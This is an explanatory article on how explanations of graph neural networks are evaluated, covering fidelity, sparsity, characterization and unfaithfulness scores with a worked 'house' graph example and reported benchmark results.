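# How explanations of graph neural networks are judged: faithfulness, contrastivity, stability and related criteria

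## Graph neural networks, their explanations and the criteria taken from other data

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that connect pairs of them. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, and a social network is a graph of people and friendships. GNNs predict the properties of drugs, flag fraud and recommend products, but as with other neural networks, their predictions come without reasons. Since about 2019, researchers have built explainers, methods that take a trained GNN and one of its predictions and return the nodes, edges or node features that mattered most. Two explainers can return different parts of the same graph for the same prediction, so researchers also study how to judge explanations. Most of the criteria they use come from earlier work on images and tables, and some don't suit graphs well.

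### Message passing

The model takes a graph as two tables of numbers. The adjacency matrix *A* has a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if an edge joins nodes *i* and *j*, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix *X* has one row per node, which might hold the type of an atom or the age of a user. If the nodes have no features, they can all start with the same value.

The network keeps a representation of every node, a list of numbers that begins as the node's features and changes in rounds, one round per layer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break a round into three computations. For each pair of neighbours the network computes a message from their current representations. Each node then aggregates the messages that reach it, for instance by adding or averaging them. Finally an update function combines the aggregate with the node's own previous representation:

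$$m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}), \qquad M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l} : j \in N_i\}), \qquad h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the representation of node *i* after round *l*, and $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours. After *k* rounds, a node's representation contains information only from nodes up to *k* edges away.

The running example is a small graph with 9 nodes and 10 edges. Nodes 1 to 5 form a house, with node 1 at the peak of the roof, nodes 2 and 3 at the corners under it, and nodes 4 and 5 at the corners of the floor. The house has six edges (1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–5). Another edge, 5–6, joins it to the chain 6–7–8–9. The model's task is to decide whether a graph contains a house.

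Suppose every node starts with the value 1, and each round replaces a node's value with its own value plus the sum of its neighbours' values.

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| After round 2, with edge 5–6 removed | 11 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

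The first round only counts neighbours, so the peak of the roof and node 7, in the middle of the chain, both get 3. The second round separates them, with 11 for the peak and 9 for node 7, because the peak's neighbours have more neighbours. A real GNN does the same with lists of numbers, learned weights and a non-linear function instead of plain addition.

The step after the last round depends on the task. In node classification, a classifier predicts a node's label from its final representation. In graph classification, a readout function first pools the representations of all nodes, for example by averaging them, and the classifier then labels the whole graph (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*). The house appears in standard test sets for both tasks. Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node houses to a random graph of 300 nodes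 and trained a GNN to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside one. The running example is closer to BA-2motifs, a test set from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). Half of its graphs contain a house and the other half a ring of five nodes, and the model has to tell them apart.

The task also limits what an explanation can contain. Only a node's surroundings can affect its label, so an explanation of that label tends to be one connected piece around the node. For a graph's label, a readout pools every node, so the explanation can consist of several separate pieces.

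### Kinds of explainer

Gradient methods, borrowed from work on image networks, compute how fast the output changes as each input changes and treat inputs with steep changes as important. The simplest, sensitivity analysis, scores an input *x* in proportion to $\|\nabla_x \phi(x)\|^2$, where $\phi$ is the GNN. In *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) object that sensitivity is a poor measure of importance, especially where the output barely responds to any input. Ying and colleagues (2019) made a stronger objection, calling such methods unsuitable for graphs because an adjacency matrix holds only 0s and 1s, and a gradient can be very large over a very small interval between them. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) report evidence that undermines this verdict in *Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark of eight explainers in which multiplying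 each input by its gradient matched or beat the more elaborate methods on most measures.

Other explainers learn a mask, a vector of attributions with one score per edge. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, gives each edge a trainable number, squeezes it to between 0 and 1, multiplies the adjacency matrix by the result, and adjusts the numbers until the masked graph still yields the original prediction $\hat{y}$:

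$$\min_{M} \; -\log P_\Phi(Y = \hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X)$$

Here *M* holds the trainable numbers, $\sigma$ squeezes them to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Extra penalties keep the mask small and push its values towards 0 or 1. The optimisation starts from scratch for every prediction. PGExplainer, from Luo and colleagues, instead trains one small network on many graphs to score each edge from the representations of its two ends. It can then explain a new graph without further training, and Luo and colleagues reported that it produced explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

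*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which scores whole connected subgraphs. It starts from the full graph and prunes nodes, using a tree search to choose which prunings to follow. The score approximates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, by adding the subgraph to many different sets of surrounding nodes and averaging how much the model's output changes.

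The other two families usually listed are decomposition and surrogate methods. Decomposition methods divide the output score among the neurons of the last layer and pass the shares back, layer by layer, to the input. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the GNN's predictions on similar inputs and explain that model instead. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) proposed the division into gradient, perturbation, decomposition and surrogate methods in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, with perturbation covering both learned masks and subgraph search. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) still uses this division.

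### From attributions to a subgraph

Most explainers return a score for every edge, but a person usually wants to see a piece of the graph. The graded scores form a soft mask. Converting them to 0s and 1s gives a hard mask, and the edges marked 1 make up the explanation subgraph. This can be done with a threshold, which keeps every edge above a fixed score, or with top-*k*, which keeps the *k* highest-scoring edges. The attributions below, invented for the running example, show how much the subgraph depends on this choice.

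| Edge | Where | Attribution | Threshold 0.6 | Top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | house | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–3 | house | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–4 | house | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–5 | house | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | house | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–6 | joining edge | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–5 | house | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–7 | chain | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–8 | chain | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–9 | chain | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.6 returns the house without its floor. Keeping the top 6 edges matches the true size of the house, but it includes the joining edge instead of the floor because the joining edge ranks higher. A threshold of 0.4 would return the complete house plus the joining edge. No cut isolates the house, so a score on any criterion that uses the hard mask depends on the cut as well as the explainer.

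On synthetic graphs, researchers often avoid the difficulty by setting *k* to the size of the pattern they planted. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both did this, but used 10 for molecules, where nobody knows the right size. Keeping a fixed fraction of the edges is not neutral either. In their experimental survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out that removing half the edges may leave the prediction unchanged for a node with many neighbours but change it for a node with few.

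A soft mask can give an edge a weight such as 0.58, which did not occur in training, and the model may respond to it as if it were new information. Yuan and colleagues' 2020 survey calls this "introduced evidence". GNNExplainer is exposed to this problem, PGExplainer less so because it samples masks close to 0 and 1, and SubgraphX avoids it by removing whole nodes. GNNExplainer also checks its soft mask against the model during optimisation, but this check doesn't cover the hard mask shown to readers, which is made afterwards by applying a cutoff.

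### Tests inherited from images and tables

**Deletion.** Covering the part of a photograph that an explanation marks as important should lower a classifier's confidence more than covering a random part. Luo and colleagues trace their reasoning about edges to similar work on images. Nerini and colleagues adapted a version from tabular data. They delete edges in order of attribution until the prediction changes, and record the output at each step. The score is the fraction of steps at which this output is lower than the output for a random order of deletion. If the explanation's order gives 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 and a random order gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55, the score is 2/3, because a tie counts as a failure. They then average the score over many random orders. The fidelity scores common in GNN papers use a simpler comparison, in which the whole explanation is removed or kept at once.

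**Sensitivity to small changes.** If faint noise on a photograph doesn't change the predicted label, the map of important pixels should barely change either. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) includes the same requirement for GNNs under the name "robustness", measured by adding noise to the input graph. This is usually called stability in work on GNNs, but Nerini and colleagues use "stability" for the agreement between repeated runs on an identical input.

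**Randomised weights.** Replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers should change the explanation of its output. If an explainer returns much the same attributions for both networks, those attributions reflect the input or the explainer's own method more than the model. Ying and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on image networks by Adebayo and others, *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, as evidence that maps of important pixels can mislead. Li and colleagues give the graph version of this test, which compares attributions from a trained GNN with those from an untrained copy.

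### What changes on a graph

Removing an edge from a graph changes the computation at the two nodes it joins, and the change spreads from there, whereas covering a patch of a photograph leaves the other pixels unchanged. The last row of the first table shows the effect of removing edge 5–6, which is not part of the house. The values of nodes 3, 4 and 5 all fall, so the classifier receives different values for three of the five house nodes.

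In many GNNs, deleting an edge also changes the weights of other edges. In a graph convolutional network, one of the most widely used kinds, the message along an edge has the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where *d* is the number of a node's neighbours plus one for the node itself. Cutting edge 5–6 lowers *d* from 4 to 3 for node 5 and from 3 to 2 for node 6. The weight then rises from 0.29 to 0.33 on edge 4–5, from 0.25 to 0.29 on edge 3–5, and from 0.33 to 0.41 on edge 6–7. The change in the output therefore combines the effect of removing one edge with the effect of strengthening three others. Edges can also matter jointly. Ying and colleagues give the case of an edge that matters only when another path completes a cycle with it, which no sum of separate edge scores can express.

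A test that removes part of the input must also specify what replaces it. An image test can blur a patch or paint it the average colour, and the image stays the same size. An edge is either present or absent, and removing nodes leaves a smaller graph, possibly of a shape that the model has never processed. Some methods use a substitute. For example, GraphMask, which scores edges separately in every layer, replaces the message on a dropped edge with a learned vector and leaves the graph's structure unchanged. Node features are easier to replace because they behave like the columns of a table. Nerini and colleagues swap them for the features of a typical example with a different prediction.

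The third difference, that nodes have no fixed order, complicates that swap. A pixel has a counterpart at the same row and column in every image of that size, but node numbers are arbitrary, and numbering the house backwards doesn't change the graph. When Nerini and colleagues borrow features for a node's neighbours, they therefore have to pair up the two sets of neighbours at random. A test that compares a graph with a slightly altered copy can keep track of which node is which, but comparing explanations across different graphs first requires matching their nodes. Ying and colleagues note that this matching is closely related to finding the largest subgraph two graphs share, a problem with no known efficient solution in general.

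### Faithful, plausible and correct explanations

All of these tests concern the model. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it convinces a person. In the experimental survey, Li and colleagues sort the existing measures of GNN explanations into these two groups, and they count agreement with a human-defined answer as a measure of plausibility. An explanation can also be true of the world, meaning that it names what determines the label, whether or not the model relied on it. This third property is easy to confuse with the other two.

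The house graph shows how a faithful explanation can differ from one that looks right to a human judge. Suppose all the training graphs without a house were plain chains. No node in a chain has three neighbours, so a GNN could reach perfect accuracy by detecting any node that does. One round of message passing is enough for this, since only such nodes reach the value 4 in the first table. A faithful explanation might then consist of node 2 and its three edges, which are only part of the house. An explanation that marks the whole house would satisfy a human judge and match the rule behind the labels, but it would misdescribe the model. The partial explanation is also more useful, because it lets a reader predict that the model will detect a house wherever three chains meet at a point.

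The same confusion arises with real data. MUTAG is a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings together with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists associate with mutation. A year later, Luo and colleagues counted the rings as a mistake because rings are common in both classes and so don't distinguish them. Both arguments are based on chemistry and the data, and neither shows whether the trained network used the rings.

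Nerini and colleagues write that "it is the model's behavior, not the oracle, that explanations must faithfully reflect". Li and colleagues argue in their experimental survey that a human-defined answer may be wrong, and that if people already knew how a model reasons, they would not need to explain it. Plausibility does have a practical advantage, because it can be checked against something a person can see. Nobody can look up what a network used, so every test of faithfulness has to infer it from the model's responses to altered graphs or altered weights.

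## Faithfulness measured by removing or keeping the explanation

Evaluators usually separate the explanation from the rest of the graph and run the model on each part. If the explanation contains what the model relied on, the output should fall when the explanation is removed and stay close to its original value when only the explanation is kept. Fidelity+ is the drop in output in the first case, and fidelity− is the drop in the second. A 2019 paper by Pope and others had already scored GNN explanations by fidelity, sparsity and contrastivity, according to an experimental survey by Li, Yang and colleagues.

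### Removing the house and keeping the house

Let *c* be the class that the model predicts on the full graph *G*, and $f(G)_c$ the probability it gives that class. *S* is the explanation subgraph and $G \setminus S$ is what remains without it. Over *N* graphs, the probability forms of the two scores are

$$\text{fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{c_i}\right], \qquad \text{fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(S_i)_{c_i}\right]$$

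Suppose the explanation in the running example is the six house edges, and the model gives "house" a probability of 0.90 on the full graph, 0.35 without those edges and 0.85 on those edges alone. Fidelity+ is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and fidelity− is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

Researchers read a high fidelity+ as a sign that the explanation is necessary and a low fidelity− as a sign that it is sufficient. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024), for example, calls an explanation necessary if the prediction changes when its features are removed. Both words are weaker here than in logic, where a necessary condition has to hold in every case, whereas fidelity+ concerns one graph with everything outside the explanation left in place.

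An explanation can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose it consists only of edge 4–5, the floor of the house. Removing that edge breaks the house, so the output might fall from 0.90 to 0.45, enough to flip the label. But a single edge doesn't resemble a house, so the output on that edge alone might be 0.12. Fidelity+ is then 0.45, which is fairly good because higher is better, while fidelity− is 0.78, which is very poor because lower is better.

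Fidelity− can also be negative, when the model is more confident in its prediction given only the explanation than given the full graph. This is usually because the rest of the graph counted against the prediction. Since smaller values are supposed to be better, −0.10 would rank above 0. That ranking is hard to defend if the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour, because an explanation that leaves out the opposing evidence overstates the model's confidence.

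Papers also differ in what they remove. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* removes nodes. Removing nodes 1 to 5 also removes the joining edge 5–6 and leaves a chain of four nodes. Removing the six house edges leaves all nine nodes, four of them without any edges, and a readout that averages over nodes still counts those four. Fidelity+ can therefore differ between the two operations for what looks like the same explanation, and deleting an edge can give a different value from silencing its message. Any of these removals can also produce graphs unlike those in the training data, a problem that *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tries to correct.

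### Probabilities, labels and the true class

The second form of each score ignores probabilities and looks only at labels. The accuracy form of fidelity+ is the drop in the model's accuracy when the explanations are missing:

$$\text{fidelity}^{+}_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\,G \setminus S} = y_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction on the full graph, $\hat{y}_i^{\,G \setminus S}$ is the prediction without the explanation, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fidelity− has the same form, but its second term uses the prediction on the explanation alone.

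PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for GNNs, implements two variants in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. The code follows *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explainers. One variant, for explanations of a "phenomenon", takes the absolute value of each difference, so a prediction that becomes correct counts the same as one that becomes wrong. The other, for explanations of a "model", ignores the true label and counts how often the prediction changes. The two variants can give very different scores. In this invented case, four graphs all contain a house, and the model chooses between "house", "ring" and "neither".

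| Graph | Prediction on full graph | Prediction without explanation | Drop in accuracy | Absolute change | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | house | ring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | house | house | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ring | house | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | ring | neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The same four explanations have a fidelity+ of 0, 0.50 or 0.75, depending on the column. The last column best matches faithfulness, which concerns what drove the model's answer, right or wrong. The explanation for graph 4 did drive the model's answer, but the two columns that depend on the true label don't show this. Despite its name, the "phenomenon" variant doesn't test whether an explanation is true of the world, because it still puts altered graphs through the model and changes only the reference label.

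Other papers list the "model" variant of fidelity as two separate quantities. Kakkad and colleagues define the probability of necessity as the percentage of graphs whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed, and the probability of sufficiency as the percentage whose prediction holds on the explanation alone. The probability of necessity is therefore fidelity+ in the "model" variant, and the probability of sufficiency is 1 − fidelity−. Li, Zhou and colleagues list the probability of sufficiency again as "explanation accuracy", so a paper that reports both "sufficiency" and "explanation accuracy" may be reporting the same measurement twice.

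Labels are easy to interpret, but they don't show the size of a change. In a two-class task, the label stays the same when the predicted class's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.51, but changes when it falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The probability form measures both falls, but the output can't fall by more than its starting value. If the model starts at 0.60 on a graph, fidelity+ can't reach 0.70, however good the explanation. Li, Yang and colleagues object to comparing fidelity across models because its range varies between models and between samples.

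Neither form covers every task. A model that predicts a number, such as a molecule's solubility, has no label to flip, and PyTorch Geometric does not compute fidelity for regression. Nerini and colleagues point out that most research focuses on node and graph classification, although applications routinely involve regression and link classification. One could still record how far the predicted number moves, but the result would be in the task's units and hard to compare between data sets.

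Soft masks cause another complication in the library's code. The code applies the mask to keep the explanation and 1 minus the mask to remove it, so an edge with an attribution of 0.58 has weight 0.58 in one test and 0.42 in the other. If a mask gives every edge 0.5, both tests use the same graph, so fidelity+ and fidelity− are equal and neither measures the effect of removing the explanation. Converting the mask to 0s and 1s beforehand avoids this.

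### Sparsity and the combined scores

Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{|G|}$$

If an explanation contains six of a graph's ten edges, its sparsity is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40. Counting nodes instead gives 1 − 5/9 = 0.44. The denominator matters more for node classification. In the test set of Ying and colleagues, the 80 houses alone have 480 edges, so an explanation of six edges has a sparsity near 0.99 relative to the whole graph, whether it is right or wrong. Counting only the edges along which messages can reach the node being explained makes more sense.

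*GraphFramEx* merges the two fidelities into one number, the characterization score. It is the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−, with weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ that PyTorch Geometric sets to 0.5 each by default:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_{+} + w_{-}}{\dfrac{w_{+}}{\text{fidelity}^{+}} + \dfrac{w_{-}}{1 - \text{fidelity}^{-}}}$$

For the house, the score is 1 / (0.5/0.55 + 0.5/0.95), or about 0.70, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so an excellent fidelity− can't make up for a very poor fidelity+. The score was designed for label-based fidelities, which lie between 0 and 1. With labels, the house would score 1, because the predicted label changes when the house is removed and stays the same when only the house is kept. Probability-based fidelities can be negative, and a negative fidelity+ makes the formula meaningless.

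The GraphXAI library, introduced in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), has an unfaithfulness score that looks only at the explanation on its own. It compares the model's complete list of class probabilities before and after the cut:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = 1 - \exp\left(-\mathrm{KL}\left(f(G)\,\|\,f(S)\right)\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

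KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two lists are identical and has no upper limit. The exponential maps it to the range from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. In the example, the lists are (0.90, 0.10) and (0.85, 0.15), so the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.85) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.15) = 0.011, and the unfaithfulness is about 0.01.

This score adds information to fidelity− only when there are three or more classes. If the probabilities change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the predicted class keeps its 0.6 and fidelity− is 0, but unfaithfulness is about 0.20 because the second most likely class has changed. For small changes in the probabilities, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the house's unfaithfulness of 0.01 doesn't mean it is five times as faithful as its fidelity− of 0.05 suggests.

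The table applies all of these scores to four possible explanations of the running example. The outputs are invented.

| Explanation | Output without it | Output on it alone | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Sparsity | Characterization | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House (6 edges) | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Floor only (1 edge) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
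| Joining edge and chain (4 edges) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Whole graph (10 edges) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The third explanation is everything the house leaves out, so its fidelity+ is the fidelity− of the house and the other way round.

Real explainers can also do well on one fidelity measure and badly on the other. In 2022, Li, Yang and colleagues tested three explainers on Cora, a citation network in which the model predicts each document's topic. They explained a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GCNII, a graph convolutional network with 64 layers in this test. For explanations kept on their own, they reported the change in accuracy, so a negative number means that accuracy fell. All values are averages over sparsities from 0.5 to 0.95.

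| Explainer | GAT: fidelity+ | GAT: accuracy change, explanation alone | GCNII: fidelity+ | GCNII: accuracy change, explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.45 | −0.22 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| GraphMask | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.60 | −0.16 |
| PGExplainer | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

On the attention network, removing the edges chosen by GNNExplainer had a larger effect than removing those chosen by GraphMask, but keeping only GraphMask's edges preserved accuracy much better. On GCNII, the results were reversed. A paper that reported only one of these measures could therefore have ranked either explainer first.

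The characterization score settles such cases by formula, but averaging over many graphs can hide the fact that every explanation fails one of the two tests. Suppose the explanation is necessary but not sufficient for half the graphs, and sufficient but not necessary for the other half. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both 0.5, and so is the characterization score, yet no explanation has both properties. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a convincing explanation must have both, and they train their explainer to raise a lower bound on the probability that it does. Even without their method, an evaluator can report the share of graphs whose explanations pass both tests. This share is never higher than the characterization score computed from labels, and it is easier to understand.

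### The whole graph as an explanation

The simplest way to score well on these measures without explaining anything is to return the entire graph, as the last row of the earlier table shows for the running example. Keeping the entire graph leaves the model's output unchanged, so fidelity− and unfaithfulness are exactly 0. Removing the explanation deletes every edge, including those that form the house. If the model gives 0.10 to the nine unconnected nodes, fidelity+ is 0.80 and the characterization score is 0.89, well above the correct explanation's 0.70.

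A perfect fidelity− is guaranteed, but a high fidelity+ depends on what the model predicts when no edges are left. Suppose the graph is a plain chain, and the model correctly predicts "no house". Removing edges can't create a house, so a model that really detects houses will still predict "no house" whichever edges are missing. Every explanation then has a probability of necessity of 0 and a probability of sufficiency of 1, so the label-based scores can't distinguish a careful explanation from a random one. BA-2motifs avoids this problem because each of its classes has its own pattern. MUTAG may have the problem if the network recognises harmless molecules by the absence of harmful groups. Separate scores for each class would reveal this, but an average over both classes would hide it.

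The standard way to prevent explainers from returning the whole graph is to control the size of their explanations. If every explainer has to leave out 70% of the edges, the fidelity scores compare different choices of the same number of edges. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) builds the limit into the training of its explainer, which scores the paths that messages take through the network. A penalty pushes the share of retained connections towards 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is the target sparsity. Nerini and colleagues instead measure compactness as a separate criterion. A size limit also makes a random baseline possible, since a random selection of the same number of edges shows how much of the score comes from size alone.

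### Two houses in one graph

Fidelity+ can also be low for a correct explanation. Suppose the graph has a second house at the end of the chain, and the model's output is 0.95. An explainer returns the first house, which is exactly the pattern the model detects. Removing it lowers the output only to 0.90, because the second house remains. On the first house alone, the output is 0.85. Fidelity+ is therefore 0.05, fidelity− is 0.10, and the characterization score is 0.09, the same as for the useless chain in the earlier table.

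The model has redundant evidence because either house would be enough. Under the definitions in *GraphFramEx*, one prediction can have several sufficient explanations, and each can look unnecessary as long as another remains in the graph. Real data have many potential sources of redundancy, such as a molecule with two NO₂ groups or a document with ten citations to papers on the same topic.

Returning both houses as the explanation would raise the score. If the output is 0.35 with both removed and 0.93 with only those two kept, fidelity+ rises to 0.60 and characterization to 0.74. Whether this makes it the better explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. A chemist who wants to make a molecule harmless needs to know every group that would have to be removed. Someone checking that the network responds to the right group needs to see only one, so including the second makes the explanation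 longer without telling them anything new.

Gui and colleagues train a separate version of their explainer for each of these purposes. One searches for edges whose removal makes the original prediction as unlikely as possible, and the other for edges that keep it as likely as possible on their own. They judge the first by fidelity+ and the second by fidelity−, both alongside sparsity. This seems a better way to handle redundancy than a combined score, because it doesn't penalise an explanation for lacking a property it wasn't meant to have. But each version is tested on something very close to its own training objective, so a good result is stronger evidence of successful optimisation than of insight into the model.

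The Shapley value, on which SubgraphX bases its search, gives partial credit for redundant evidence. Fidelity+ measures the effect of the first house only when the second is present, where adding it raises the output by 0.05. The Shapley value also considers the graph with neither house, where adding the first raises the output from 0.35 to 0.90, a gain of 0.55. If only the two houses vary, the average gain is 0.30 for each, so neither looks worthless. Computing the Shapley value takes many model runs because the number of combinations multiplies with each additional part.

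A safeguard that takes less computation is to look at the two fidelities separately. When both are close to 0, the explanation is enough on its own but the model can also do without it, which is consistent with redundancy but doesn't prove it. In the Cora results, PGExplainer shows this pattern on GCNII, with a fidelity+ of 0.11 and no loss of accuracy when only its edges are kept. Redundant citations could be the reason, but the network may also have had little need for citations, because each document's own words are features that stay in place when the edges are cut.

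### Equal sparsity on unequal graphs

Fixing the sparsity prevents an explainer from returning the whole graph as its explanation, but it treats graphs of different sizes unequally. At a sparsity of 0.40, an explainer may keep six edges of the running example, exactly enough for the house. In a 100-edge graph containing the same house, it may keep 60 edges, enough for the house and 54 others. At a sparsity of 0.94, it can still keep the whole house in the large graph, but it can't keep even one edge in the small graph, which makes the task there impossible. Averaging fidelity over both graphs at the same sparsity therefore combines results from tasks of unequal difficulty.

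Fixing the number of edges solves this case, because six is the right number for both graphs. It works less well when the relevant pattern varies in size, as it does in molecules, or when some graphs contain one house and others two.

The more common reply is to avoid choosing a size and report a curve. The evaluator computes fidelity at several levels of sparsity and either plots the results or reduces them to an average or an area. Two explainers with invented values of fidelity+ show why this helps:

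| Sparsity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Explainer B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

At a sparsity of 0.4, B looks better, but the curve shows that B needs many edges to reach that score, while A finds the most important ones first. A is better overall, with an area under the curve of 0.31 to B's 0.27. However, the area depends on the sparsity range, and between 0.2 and 0.6 B is slightly ahead, with 0.23 to A's 0.22. Li, Yang and colleagues average from 0.5 upwards, which is reasonable if people will only read small explanations, but a different lower limit could change the ranking. A paper that reports only the area should at least state the range.

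PyTorch Geometric's function for the area under a fidelity curve divides fidelity+ by 1 − fidelity− at every point and computes the area under the resulting ratio. A higher fidelity− is worse, but it shrinks the denominator and so raises the ratio. With fidelity+ at 0.55, the ratio is 0.58 when fidelity− is 0.05 and 1.10 when fidelity− is 0.50. An explainer can therefore get a larger area by returning subgraphs that reproduce the prediction less well. The area under the characterization score doesn't have this problem, since that score drops whenever either fidelity gets worse.

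Li, Yang and colleagues turn the comparison round. Instead of fixing the size and measuring the quality, they fix the quality and measure the size. Their "explanation confidence" is

$$\text{EC} = 1 - \frac{\left|f(G)_c - f(S)_c\right|}{f(G)_c}$$

For the house, the confidence is 1 − 0.05/0.90 = 0.94. Dividing by the original output makes confident and hesitant predictions easier to compare, and taking the absolute value of the difference penalises an explanation whether it makes the model too sure or less sure. For every prediction, the measure averages the highest sparsity at which the explanation still reaches each of ten confidence levels, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The house would pass every level up to 0.90 and fail at 0.95.

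They state that explanation confidence always lies between 0 and 1, which is true for two classes, but with more it can be negative. If the model assigns its predicted class a probability of 0.40 on the full graph and 0.90 on the explanation, the result is 1 − 0.50/0.40 = −0.25. Graph size still affects the score. The same six-edge house has a sparsity of 0.40 in the small graph and 0.94 in the large one, so a data set of large graphs will produce better averages from equally good explanations. This doesn't distort comparisons between explainers on one data set, because they all explain the same graphs. The measure also doesn't test necessity, so an explainer that returns one of two houses gets full credit.

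## Scores distorted by unfamiliar graphs, and the proposed corrections

Fidelity scores are meaningful only if the model still behaves normally on a graph with parts removed. A GNN trained on whole molecules can't be expected to give a sensible answer for two bonds on their own, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar (distribution shift) rather than because evidence was removed. The corrections proposed since 2021 change what replaces the removed parts, how much the evaluator removes, or the model itself.

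### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar graph

Suppose every graph in the training data of the running example is connected. After two rounds of its message passing, every node in a connected graph of three or more nodes has a value of at least 5. Removing the six house edges leaves nodes 1 to 4 without neighbours, so they keep their starting value of 1, which the classifier never received in training. If its output falls from 0.90 to 0.35, fidelity+ is 0.55 whether the drop was caused by the loss of the house or by the unfamiliar values of the four isolated nodes.

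Removing only edge 2–3 gives a cleaner test, because it turns the house into a ring of five. In a data set such as BA-2motifs, where half the graphs contain a ring, the result looks like an ordinary training graph. The model might now give "house" a probability of 0.05, so cutting one edge would lower the output more than cutting all six, which left it at 0.35. This makes little sense if the drop measures evidence, but it is easy to explain if the 0.35 was little more than a guess.

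Fidelity− has the same weakness. The node values add up to 97 for the full graph and 59 for the house alone, so a model that sums over nodes may be responding to the smaller total. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of MUTAG, where the NO₂ group has only two edges and is much smaller than a whole molecule. The paper also constructs an extreme case, in which a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains a particular cycle through all its nodes and has enough edges. The cycle is the right explanation, but it has too few edges on its own, so even a perfect classifier does not assign it to class 1. Fidelity+ and fidelity− are then equal, and their difference, a common summary score, is 0.

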